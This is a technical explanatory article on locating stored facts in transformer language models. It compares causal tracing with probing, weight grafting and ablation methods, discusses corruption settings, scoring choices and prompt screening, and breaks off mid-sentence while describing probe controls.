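# Checking causal tracing of factual knowledge against probes, weight analysis and other localization methods

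## What it means to say where a language model stores a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good one puts nearly all of its probability on "Seattle". It has no database to look this up in, so the information must somehow be in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have been trying for several years to find out where. Meng, Bau and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They concluded that the model recalls facts in one kind of component, in the middle layers, as it processes the end of the subject's name. Their main evidence came from causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in the input, restores one internal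 state at a time, and measures how much each restoration raises the probability of the right answer.

Where a fact is stored matters to anyone who wants to change what a model contains. To correct an outdated fact without retraining, an engineer has to choose which weights to change, and Meng and colleagues chose theirs based on the tracing result. Removing private or hazardous knowledge is harder, because the engineer also has to show that it is gone and that no other prompt will bring it back, and auditors have much the same concern. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, warn that an edit that targets one way of asking for a fact may leave it intact when the model is asked another way, and that a test in a single format gives only a partial view of what a model encodes.

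### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example prompt becomes "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". At each token position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

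$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both simply add something to what is already there.

Attention moves information between positions. It gives each token a weighted mixture of transformed states from its own position and earlier ones, never from later ones. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. The MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out some detail, its output is

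$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $x$ is the incoming state, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the vectors $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the weights of neuron $j$. When $x$ matches $k_j$, the neuron adds $v_j$ to the stream. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describes the common reading of this as a key-value memory: one vector detects a pattern and the other writes out what goes with it. A neuron with a key for the Space Needle could have a value that points towards Seattle.

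After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes that final state as the sum of the input embedding (the vector that the token starts with) and everything that every attention and MLP layer has added at that position. So "Seattle" can become the most probable next token because one component raised its score a lot or because twenty each raised it a little, and nothing in the architecture favours either.

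Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies $s$ and $r$, and the model has to produce $o$. For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle", which falls to 0.001 after random noise is added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. A token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so no state before "le", the last token of "Space Needle", can reflect the whole name. This is why so much of the literature looks at the last subject token.

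### Recall in three stages

Geva and colleagues give the standard account of how the pieces work together. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly.

In the stage Geva and colleagues call enrichment, the early MLP layers write many attributes of the subject into the residual stream at the subject's last token. To measure this, they converted the hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and calculated the share of the top 50 that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they call the attributes rate. In GPT-2, the rate starts at 4.1% for the averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens and approaches 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position, the rate in a later layer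 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered the rate by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final token. When Geva and colleagues blocked that token from attending to the tokens outside the subject, the probability of the answer dropped by 35 to 45%. Blocking had the largest effect in layers before those where the subject mattered.

In the last step, extraction, the state at "of" already reflects the request for a city. In the middle-to-upper layers it attends to "le" and extracts the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. Blocking this attention cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer added an update at the final position that ranked the answer first, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention seems to select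 the attribute rather than just copy that state.

The account has held up well as a broad outline, though Geva and colleagues concede that the ranking of vocabulary tokens only approximates what a hidden state contains, especially in early layers. They also found an attention head whose own weights map the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. This leaves open whether the fact is stored in the early MLPs, the upper attention heads, or both.

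### Four questions that "where is the fact?" runs together

Part of the difficulty is that people ask the same words about different things:

- Which weights supply "Seattle" when the prompt gives the subject and the relation?
- Which hidden states carry it, in the sense that the answer depends on them?
- From which hidden states can someone decode it, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a hidden state?
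- Where does an intervention change it?

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that in a 28-layer model the MLPs of layers 3 to 6 write "Seattle" into the residual stream at "le", where it stays, and that one attention head in layer 17 copies it to "of". The weights that supply the fact are then mostly in layers 3 to 6. The states at "le" carry the fact from layer 6 to layer 16, and the states at "of" carry it after that. A probe could decode "Seattle" at "le" up to layer 28, because nothing erases it, even though no component reads it there after layer 17. An engineer could also change the model's answer to "Paris" by editing the MLP of layer 10 to add a strong "Paris" signal at "le", although layer 10 had no part in the original recall.

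Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as evidence about which hidden states carry a fact, so any claim about the weights is a further inference. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* why that inference is risky. Replacing a hidden state also overwrites everything that earlier layers put into it, so the result can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. They instead fine-tune a model on new facts, such as invented films with real actors, and then run the original model with the fine-tuned weights switched in only at chosen token positions. The model came close to full fine-tuned performance when the new weights were active at the first actor's name and the final token, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when they were active everywhere except those two positions. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough.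 For example, the new weights at the final token could retrieve the fact even when only the original weights had processed the subject. Facts from the original training may be stored differently from these fine-tuned ones, but in this experiment a search limited to the subject's tokens would have missed the retrieval at the final token.

The distinction between carrying and decoding a fact also shows up in practice. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden states at a given layer, fed them to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average that was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, by contrast, the attributes rate keeps rising far beyond the early layers. The comparison is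 loose because the models differ, but it suggests that subject states keep gaining decodable content well after they contain enough for the model to answer the question.

Even the word "carry" needs care, because a state can be necessary for the right answer without being sufficient to produce it. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the subject state from that layer onwards with one from a different subject, LLaMA lost the right answer in 99.5% of cases. When they supplied the original state to the later layers but kept the other subject's states in all the earlier ones, LLaMA recovered the answer in only about 56% of cases.

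Hase and colleagues found that how well editing a layer works is almost unrelated to how strongly causal tracing points to that layer.

All four questions also rest on the assumption that a fact is stored in one place, which two results from 2026 make doubtful. For about 80% of the facts they tested, Hochman and colleagues could force the model to reach the right answer through a different set of layers, usually deeper ones. They leave open whether the model uses those routes without intervention. Elhelo and colleagues compared ways of asking for a fact, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each pair of a fact and a format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would reduce accuracy only on that pair. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set cut accuracy on its own pair by 29 to 89%,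 and by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Because they optimized the search for this selectivity, the result shows that format-specific components exist but does not rule out shared ones. Still, a claim about where a fact is stored is incomplete without a description of how the model was asked for it.

### The grain of an answer

Answers also differ in how specific they are. Some name a range of layers, such as "the MLPs of layers 4 to 9", while others name a single layer, such as "layer 6". An answer can also name one weight matrix within a layer, as Meng and colleagues do with their editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes only the second matrix of one MLP. Even more specific answers name individual neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that early MLP layers contain sparse neurons that respond to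 single entities, and that manipulating these neurons affects recall. The evidence is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models studied.

Neurons are an awkward unit, however, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues describe the usual alternative, a direction, which is a fixed combination of the hidden state vector's coordinates. Projecting a hidden state onto the direction measures how strongly the direction is present in that state. Directions are a more natural unit in the residual stream because no operation there singles out individual coordinates. But a direction is a pattern in hidden states, so it bears on where a fact is carried or can be decoded, and not on where it is stored, until someone identifies the weights that write it.

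Two methods can agree on the broad region where a fact is stored but disagree on the exact location. If one method picks layers 3 to 8 and another picks a neuron in layer 5, their results are compatible, but we learn little from that agreement. Ranges can also mislead by suggesting that every layer inside them takes part. For each recalled fact, Hochman and colleagues removed layers until they could remove no more without losing the answer. The remaining set skipped at least one layer along the way in 78.6% of cases for Qwen3 8B and 33.1% for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

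### When a second method is independent of causal tracing

A second map of where a model stores a fact supports the first only to the extent that the second method could have produced a different map. Three tests determine how far this is true of a check on causal tracing.

A method used to check causal tracing should not rely on tracing results to choose which layers or tokens to examine. If a researcher trains probes only at the token "le" in layers 10 to 20 because tracing pointed there, the probes cannot find the fact anywhere else.

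The method used to check causal tracing also shouldn't score components by the same output probability. If both methods rank components by how much the probability of "Seattle" changes, they will share the limitations of that measure. For example, when a researcher disables a component that has a backup, the backup takes over and the probability hardly changes, so both methods give the component a low score even if it was contributing before.

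Finally, it should not rest on the same prompts and corruption. Much of this literature uses CounterFact, a dataset of short English completions that Meng and colleagues built. Changing the corruption alone can also change the result. Hochman and colleagues fed states from a different subject to the layers outside a path. When they instead used uncorrupted earlier states of the same subject, the average end point of the alternative routes in LLaMA moved from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7.

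In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on more model families. They identified early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models, as in earlier work, but early attention layers in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen. This is good evidence that the locations causal tracing identifies depend on the model, but it does little to check causal tracing itself because it uses the same method. The table applies the tests to this work and to the other intervention methods described so far.

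| Method | Starts from traced layers or tokens? | Scores by the answer's probability? | Shares prompts or corruption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring and severing states (Choe and colleagues) | Yes, focuses on the last subject token | Yes | Both |
| Blocking attention (Geva and colleagues) | No | Yes | Prompts |
| Zeroing layers, scored by attributes rate (Geva and colleagues) | Last subject token, on separate grounds; all layers | No | Prompts |
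| Minimal sets of layers (Hochman and colleagues) | Subject tokens only; all layers | Nearly: does the top answer survive? | Prompts |
| Search for format-specific components (Elhelo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Neither |
| Weight grafting (Nief and colleagues) | No | Nearly: is the answer in the top five? | Neither |

None of the six passes cleanly. The most common failure is in scoring, which is hard to avoid when researchers intervene on a model and then observe its output. The attributes rate avoids this problem, and researchers could easily measure it on new prompts.

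When two methods share parts of their procedure, their agreement loses much more of its value as evidence than their disagreement does. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring the early attention layers brought the answer back strongly, while severing those layers barely reduced the effect. The conflict most likely comes from the interventions themselves, because the two procedures use the same prompts, noise and score.

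## Running causal tracing to get the map to be checked

Checking causal tracing against a second method first requires a causal tracing map for the same model and facts that the second method will use. Published maps are a poor substitute because the result depends on the prompts, the noise and the scoring. Causal tracing needs no training, only many runs of the model in which some internal states are overwritten.

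### The procedure

It only makes sense to trace facts that the model can recall. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, continue prompts from CounterFact. They kept the cases where it named the right object before any other capitalized word, cut the text off just before the object, and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. Each prompt then goes through three kinds of run:

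1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. Save every hidden state and every attention and MLP output, and note the probability of the right answer, $P_{\text{clean}}$.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The probability of the right answer falls to $P_{\text{corr}}$.
3. In the restored run, corrupt the subject again, but at one token position and one layer overwrite the state with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual. Call the resulting probability $P_{\text{rest}}$.

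Researchers have to repeat the restored run for every combination of token position and layer. The score for each combination is its indirect effect, $P_{\text{rest}} - P_{\text{corr}}$, which we would normally expect to be at most the total effect, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}$. To average over prompts of different lengths, researchers group positions by role, such as the last subject token or the last token of the prompt.

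Hase and colleagues divide one by the other to get a normalized effect:

$$\frac{P_{\text{rest}} - P_{\text{corr}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}}$$

A score of 0 means that restoring the state left the answer's probability at its corrupted value, and 1 means that it returned the probability to its clean value. For the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring some state raised it to a hypothetical 0.5, the normalized effect would be $(0.5 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001) = 0.499/0.922$, or about 0.54.

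Normalizing changes how much each fact counts in the average. A second, invented fact might have a clean probability of 0.20, a corrupted one of 0.05 and a restored one of 0.15. Its raw effect of 0.10 is a fifth of the Space Needle's, but its normalized effect of 0.67 is higher. A raw average therefore mostly reflects facts with a high clean probability. A normalized average can be distorted by facts with a tiny total effect, so it is sensible to drop them. If noise lowers a probability only from 0.05 to 0.04, for example, an accidental rise of 0.01 counts as full recovery.

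### The original result

Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect they reported as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last subject token recovered up to 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect, with the peak at layer 15.

A hidden state contains the output of every earlier layer, so restoring it doesn't separate the effect of MLPs from that of attention. To separate them, they restored only the outputs of one kind of module. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. The claim that MLPs recall the fact comes mainly from this difference.

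The same map has a second, less discussed peak at the final token of the prompt. Restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 there raised the answer's average probability to 16.5%, the highest for either kind of module, whereas the best MLP window at the subject raised it to 15.0%. Meng and colleagues consider strong effects at the final token unsurprising, since the prediction comes next, and propose that attention copies the answer from the subject. That fits the extraction stage described earlier, but the scores alone don't show that the late peak is copying and the early one is recall.

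They also ran a severing test, in which they restored a state at the last subject token but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead made no comparable difference. This suggests that the middle MLPs have to process information in the early states before the model can answer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the analysis on the newer Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between severing MLPs and severing attention is largest in layers 3 to 10.

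Meng and colleagues hypothesize from these results that the middle MLPs store facts. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. On their account, then, the peak layer does not identify where a particular fact is stored.

### Settings that move the map

The noise must be strong enough to disrupt recall. Meng and colleagues draw it from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and repeat each prompt with ten different draws. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly see any indirect effects. Uniform noise, or noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller but usable effects. The scale also depends on the model. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used 0.025, while Hase and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-J,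 report 0.094. Maps from the two papers may therefore not be comparable even for the same model.

A bigger change is to replace the subject instead of adding noise to it, such as swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the MLP effect at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable with a substituted subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

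Their explanation is that noise produces embeddings unlike anything the model saw in training, which disrupts more than the recall of the fact. The evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. The attention heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer them brought back only about half of the original score with noise, but all of it with a substituted name.

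Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution where possible, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the peaks were sharper under substitution. The two corruptions also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, another European landmark, leaves a lot of shared information in place, so tracing only has to restore what distinguishes the two. This may partly explain a weaker peak.

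The score matters as well, and it affects the part of the result that people tend to treat as settled, the role of the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda compared probability with the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that a token gets before the model turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". For each combination of corruption and score, they divided the effects at the last subject token, summed over layers, by those at the middle tokens of the subject:

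| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the last subject token scores lower than the middle ones. A likely reason is that probability barely registers small steps. Raising "Paris" from 0.0001 to 0.001 multiplies its odds by about ten but adds only 0.0009 to its probability. Probability is also a poor way to find components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already pushed "Seattle" down to 0.001, its probability can fall by at most another 0.001. It is therefore worth computing the map with both probability and logit difference.

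The number of layers restored together also affects the results. Meng and colleagues use ten for MLP and attention outputs, and Hase and colleagues use five by default. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several MLP layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.40 times as high with three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, or the window may keep corrupted information out. In both cases the score belongs to the whole window, although the plot shows it at the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

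Windows also distort scores at the ends of the map. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This raises layer 5's score relative to layer 1's, so peaks cluster around layer 5. When they made the window smaller, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers. Zhang and Nanda ignore high scores in the first few layers of GPT-2 because, they note, the first MLP has a large influence on the output whatever the task. Layer numbers also differ between papers, since Meng and colleagues count from 0 and Hase and colleagues from 1.

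Finally, one has to choose which token's scores to use. Using only the last subject token works for most facts, but Meng and colleagues show exceptions. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player. Hase and colleagues avoid missing such cases by taking the highest score across all tokens at each layer, but a peak in a late layer may then come from the final token of the prompt and have little to do with the subject. (Their finding that tracing doesn't predict editing success holds with either choice.) Keeping the scores for every token and layer avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

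### How much the map varies

Individual facts often differ from the averages. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and recorded the layer with the highest score for each. Many peaks fall outside layers 4 to 9, the range they give for edits based on the averaged results, and some are in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Clipping the windows and choosing the highest-scoring token may account for some of this, but the original data show a similar spread. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues report that the best MLP window for each prompt restores the answer to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed window at the last subject token. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the 23.6% figure, so not all of the gap comes from prompts peaking in different places.

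Hase and colleagues also counted how many facts have an effect concentrated in a few layers, meaning that no more than three other layers reached half of the peak score. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. The criterion is too strict for this low count to be strong evidence that facts are spread out. With a window of five layers, a single decisive layer would fall inside five neighbouring windows, so four layers besides the peak would score highly and the fact would not qualify.

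The wording of the prompt also moves the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing models and tries it on GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and a wording about the most iconic structure to layer 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. These are a handful of examples from a demonstration, and Benz and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions would need a proper study. They also observed that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The examples are enough reason to distrust a single layer number, such as the one an editing method needs, but they don't refute the claim about the middle layers.

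### Recall, guesswork and relations

Some of the variation may arise because a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that much of this literature uses. They judged that a model could probably answer 510 of them using heuristics, and that 365 concern facts too obscure for GPT-2 XL to have memorized.

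The PRISM procedure produces four separate test sets. To count as exact recall, an answer must be correct, appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, concern a well-known subject, and trigger none of the filters that detect heuristics. The heuristics set uses invented people, about whom the model can't have memorized anything. The guesses set contains answers of the right type that the model doesn't give consistently when the prompt is paraphrased. The fourth set contains ordinary text with no fact to complete.

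In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesses and ordinary text, the strongest effects were in late layers at the final token, and for heuristics no position stood out. Results were broadly the same in two Llama 2 models. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal parts, the mixture showed the same peak as exact recall, even though two thirds of the prompts were heuristics and guesses, which did not show it when traced separately.

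This is the best support so far for the original reading, because the peak appears when the model has memorized the fact and not otherwise. It also means that an average over unscreened prompts can suggest a general mechanism when only a minority of the prompts produce the peak. The screening is imperfect. Saynova and colleagues estimate what a model has memorized from Wikipedia page views, and they admit that some heuristics get past the filters. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 different facts.

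Confidence may also explain part of the difference. Their results changed with the probability of the answer within each set, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that higher confidence sharpens a model's traces without moving them. A good comparison would match the sets on confidence. Whatever the cause, screening the prompts before comparing tracing with a second method is worthwhile, since the two maps could otherwise disagree only because one method is more sensitive to the guesses.

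Most of these experiments corrupt the subject. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added the noise to the relation instead, which in the Space Needle prompt would be words such as "is in the city of". In tests on 1,207 facts with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the important locations moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately.

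That conclusion goes too far. Tracing can only follow the information that the corruption removed. If the relation is missing and the subject is intact, the restored states have to bring back what the prompt is asking for. That information would probably take a different route through the model even if the fact were stored in one place. The experiment does show that the usual map describes only how the model processes the subject, though the model also needs the relation to answer.

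### Differences between architectures

The general pattern holds across several models. Meng and colleagues found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in models from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the peak layers differed. The exceptions are the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts per model and found that, in these two families, attention had a strong effect that was highly concentrated in a single early layer.

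Since the severing test didn't confirm the result, Choe and colleagues tried a third intervention. They set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured a version of the attributes rate that also counts tokens close in meaning to the associated words. Early attention again mattered more than the MLPs in Qwen and DeepSeek. They conclude that the severing test doesn't suppress attention enough, and that these models store facts in early attention layers.

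Another explanation is that early attention combines the tokens of the subject's name. The token "le" means nothing until attention brings in "Space" and "Need" from the earlier positions. Restoring that step would help recall a lot, and removing it would damage everything that follows, whether or not the attention weights contain any facts. Meng and colleagues saw stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and similarly suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name in just one or two of them. Depth can't fully explain the difference, though, because the LLaMA model that Choe and colleagues highlight has 16 layers and follows the GPT pattern, while their Qwen model has 28 and doesn't.

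### Why a restored state says little about the weights

The same ambiguity affects the MLP result. Suppose restoring the MLP outputs of layers 8 to 17 at "le" brings "Seattle" back. Those outputs then carry enough information for the rest of the model to reach the answer. But the model computed them from clean inputs, so these layers may only have passed the information along.

Layers 8 to 17 would get a high score under any of three explanations. Their weights may have turned a representation of the Space Needle into "Seattle". Layer 5 may have already written "Seattle", with the later MLPs only amplifying it. Or the MLPs may have only identified the building, and an attention head in a later layer may have supplied the city from its own weights, as some heads in GPT-2 and GPT-J appear able to do.

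Restoring whole hidden states is even less specific. The clean state at "le" in a very early layer may contain nothing about Seattle, but it can still score well because it identifies the subject as the Space Needle, and later layers can use that to retrieve the rest.

The severing test narrows this down somewhat. If early states lose their effect when the MLPs are frozen, those states didn't yet contain all the information required for the answer, and the MLPs must have added something. That could be the city or a clearer representation of the subject. Some of the drop may also come from wrong information in the frozen outputs, which the model computed for a garbled subject. Finding out whether a layer's weights supply "Seattle" requires examining what they do with a given input, or replacing them and checking whether the fact is lost.

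## Locating facts with probes on hidden states

Probing avoids the scoring problem that most checks on causal tracing share. The researcher saves hidden states from uncorrupted runs of the model and trains a small classifier to predict the answer from them, so the score doesn't depend on the model's output probability. However, a probe only finds where a fact can be decoded, and using that result to identify the weights that supply the fact takes careful design.

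### The procedure

The sport that an athlete plays is a convenient test case. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind built *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on how models recall facts, around it. A study of this kind goes as follows:

1. Choose a relation with few possible answers and hundreds of subjects. The answers should begin with different tokens, and the subjects' names should give little away.
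2. Keep the subjects for which the model gives the right answer, and balance the answers.
3. Run the model on a prompt for each subject. Save the hidden state at the last subject token after every layer, along with the token embeddings and each layer's attention and MLP outputs.
4. Split the subjects into a training set and a test set, for example 80% and 20%.
5. Fit a logistic regression for each layer on the training subjects and measure its accuracy on the test subjects.
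6. Plot accuracy by layer, and repeat with several random splits to see how much the curve moves.

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the hidden state at the last subject token after layer $\ell$. For each possible answer $c$, the probe has a weight vector $w_c^{\ell}$ and a bias $b_c^{\ell}$, and it gives that answer the probability

$$P(c \mid x^{\ell}) = \frac{\exp(w_c^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_c^{\ell})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_{c'}^{\ell})}$$

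Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize the average of $-\log P$ for the right answer, usually with a penalty on large weights. Each layer needs its own probe because the model may represent the sport along different directions in different layers.

Testing on unseen subjects is the most important part of the design. No general rule links a name to a sport, so if Tim Duncan is not in the training set, the probe can only classify him correctly if his hidden state has something in common with those of other basketball players. Apart from clues in the name itself, what they share has to come from the model's weights. Accuracy on the training subjects is very weak evidence by comparison. *Fact Finding* used 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B, whose hidden states have 2,560 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

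The filter in step 2 can let correct guesses through. Google DeepMind point out that a model guessing among three sports for a thousand unfamiliar athletes will get about 333 right. They reduced the problem by keeping only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Requiring the right answer across several paraphrases, as Saynova and colleagues do, would reduce it further.

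In a prompt where the relation follows the subject, the state at the last subject token can't depend on the relation. The probe therefore measures what the model retrieves when it reads the name, before the relation appears. Earlier text could still hint at the relation. The *Fact Finding* prompts began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, so Google DeepMind also tested the athlete's name with only a start-of-text marker before it, and accuracy fell only a little.

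Google DeepMind chose to probe the last name token partly based on evidence from patching and earlier work. An independent check on causal tracing should cover every token and layer, which Google DeepMind notes takes little compute with probes.

### Reading the curve

Suppose that a six-layer model recalls three equally common sports, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, and that the probes produce these invented results:

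| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the residual stream | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gain over the previous layer | | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy from the MLP output alone | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Layers 3 and 4 are the candidate storage site because they account for 0.50 of the 0.59 total rise in the probe's score after layer 1. The score peaks at layers 5 and 6, but that does not make them the storage site, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A probe would still reach 0.90 there if those two layers added nothing.

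The last row changes the reading of the late layers because the MLP output contains only what that layer writes. The 0.36 in layer 6 suggests that its MLP writes almost nothing linearly readable about the sport and that the 0.93 in the stream comes from earlier layers. Layer 5 is harder to interpret because its output predicts the sport well, yet the stream gains only 0.03. It may be amplifying what layers 3 and 4 wrote, since its input already contains their results, or it may be looking up the sport a second time. A researcher could test this by removing the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4 and probing layer 5 again. If accuracy holds up, layer 5 has its own route to the fact, whereas a collapse would mean it depends on the earlier layers, although it may still contribute part of the lookup.

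Once attention has brought the athlete's whole name to the last token, anyone with a list of athletes and their sports could work out the sport from that state, so strictly speaking the MLPs add no information about the athlete. They convert the name into a form from which a linear probe can read the sport, and the weights that do this serve as the list. A rise in probe accuracy is therefore a sign of storage. It isn't conclusive, because a layer could also take a sport that an earlier layer had written in a nonlinear code and make it linear.

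Small differences in probe accuracy between layers deserve little weight. With 300 test subjects and an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.017, so one test split can't reliably distinguish 0.90 from 0.93.

Probing attention outputs in the same way could help with the dispute over Qwen models, where Choe and colleagues place facts in early attention. If early attention only assembles the subject's name, a probe on its output should predict the answer for unseen subjects little better than a probe on the name's embeddings, and accuracy should rise at a later MLP. A sharp rise in accuracy at the attention output would support their view.

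### Controls

A high accuracy can come from the probe, from the name or from the model, and different controls deal with each.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. As Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, the researcher trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels. The gap between the two probes' performance is called selectivity. For facts, this would mean giving each athlete a random sport. The control is informative when the same athlete appears in both the training and test sets, for example in different paraphrases, because the probe can then memorize that Tim Duncan has the label "baseball". If the probe scores 0.93 on the true labels and 0.60 on the random ones, a lot of the original accuracy could come from recognizing individuals. Splitting the data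 by subject, so that no athlete appears in both sets, protects better against this. The control then adds nothing, because random labels give chance accuracy by design.

Google DeepMind observe that even the embedding of an athlete's last name token often contains some indication of the sport. The accuracy of a probe on the embeddings alone is therefore the right baseline for the later layers. For names with several tokens, the baseline should include the embeddings of all of them. Otherwise, the probe's accuracy will rise as soon as attention brings in the first name, and the rise will look like recall.

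Accuracy is also a crude score, since it ignores how confidently the probe answers. Ju and colleagues replace it with usable information, which they calculate for a given family of probes:

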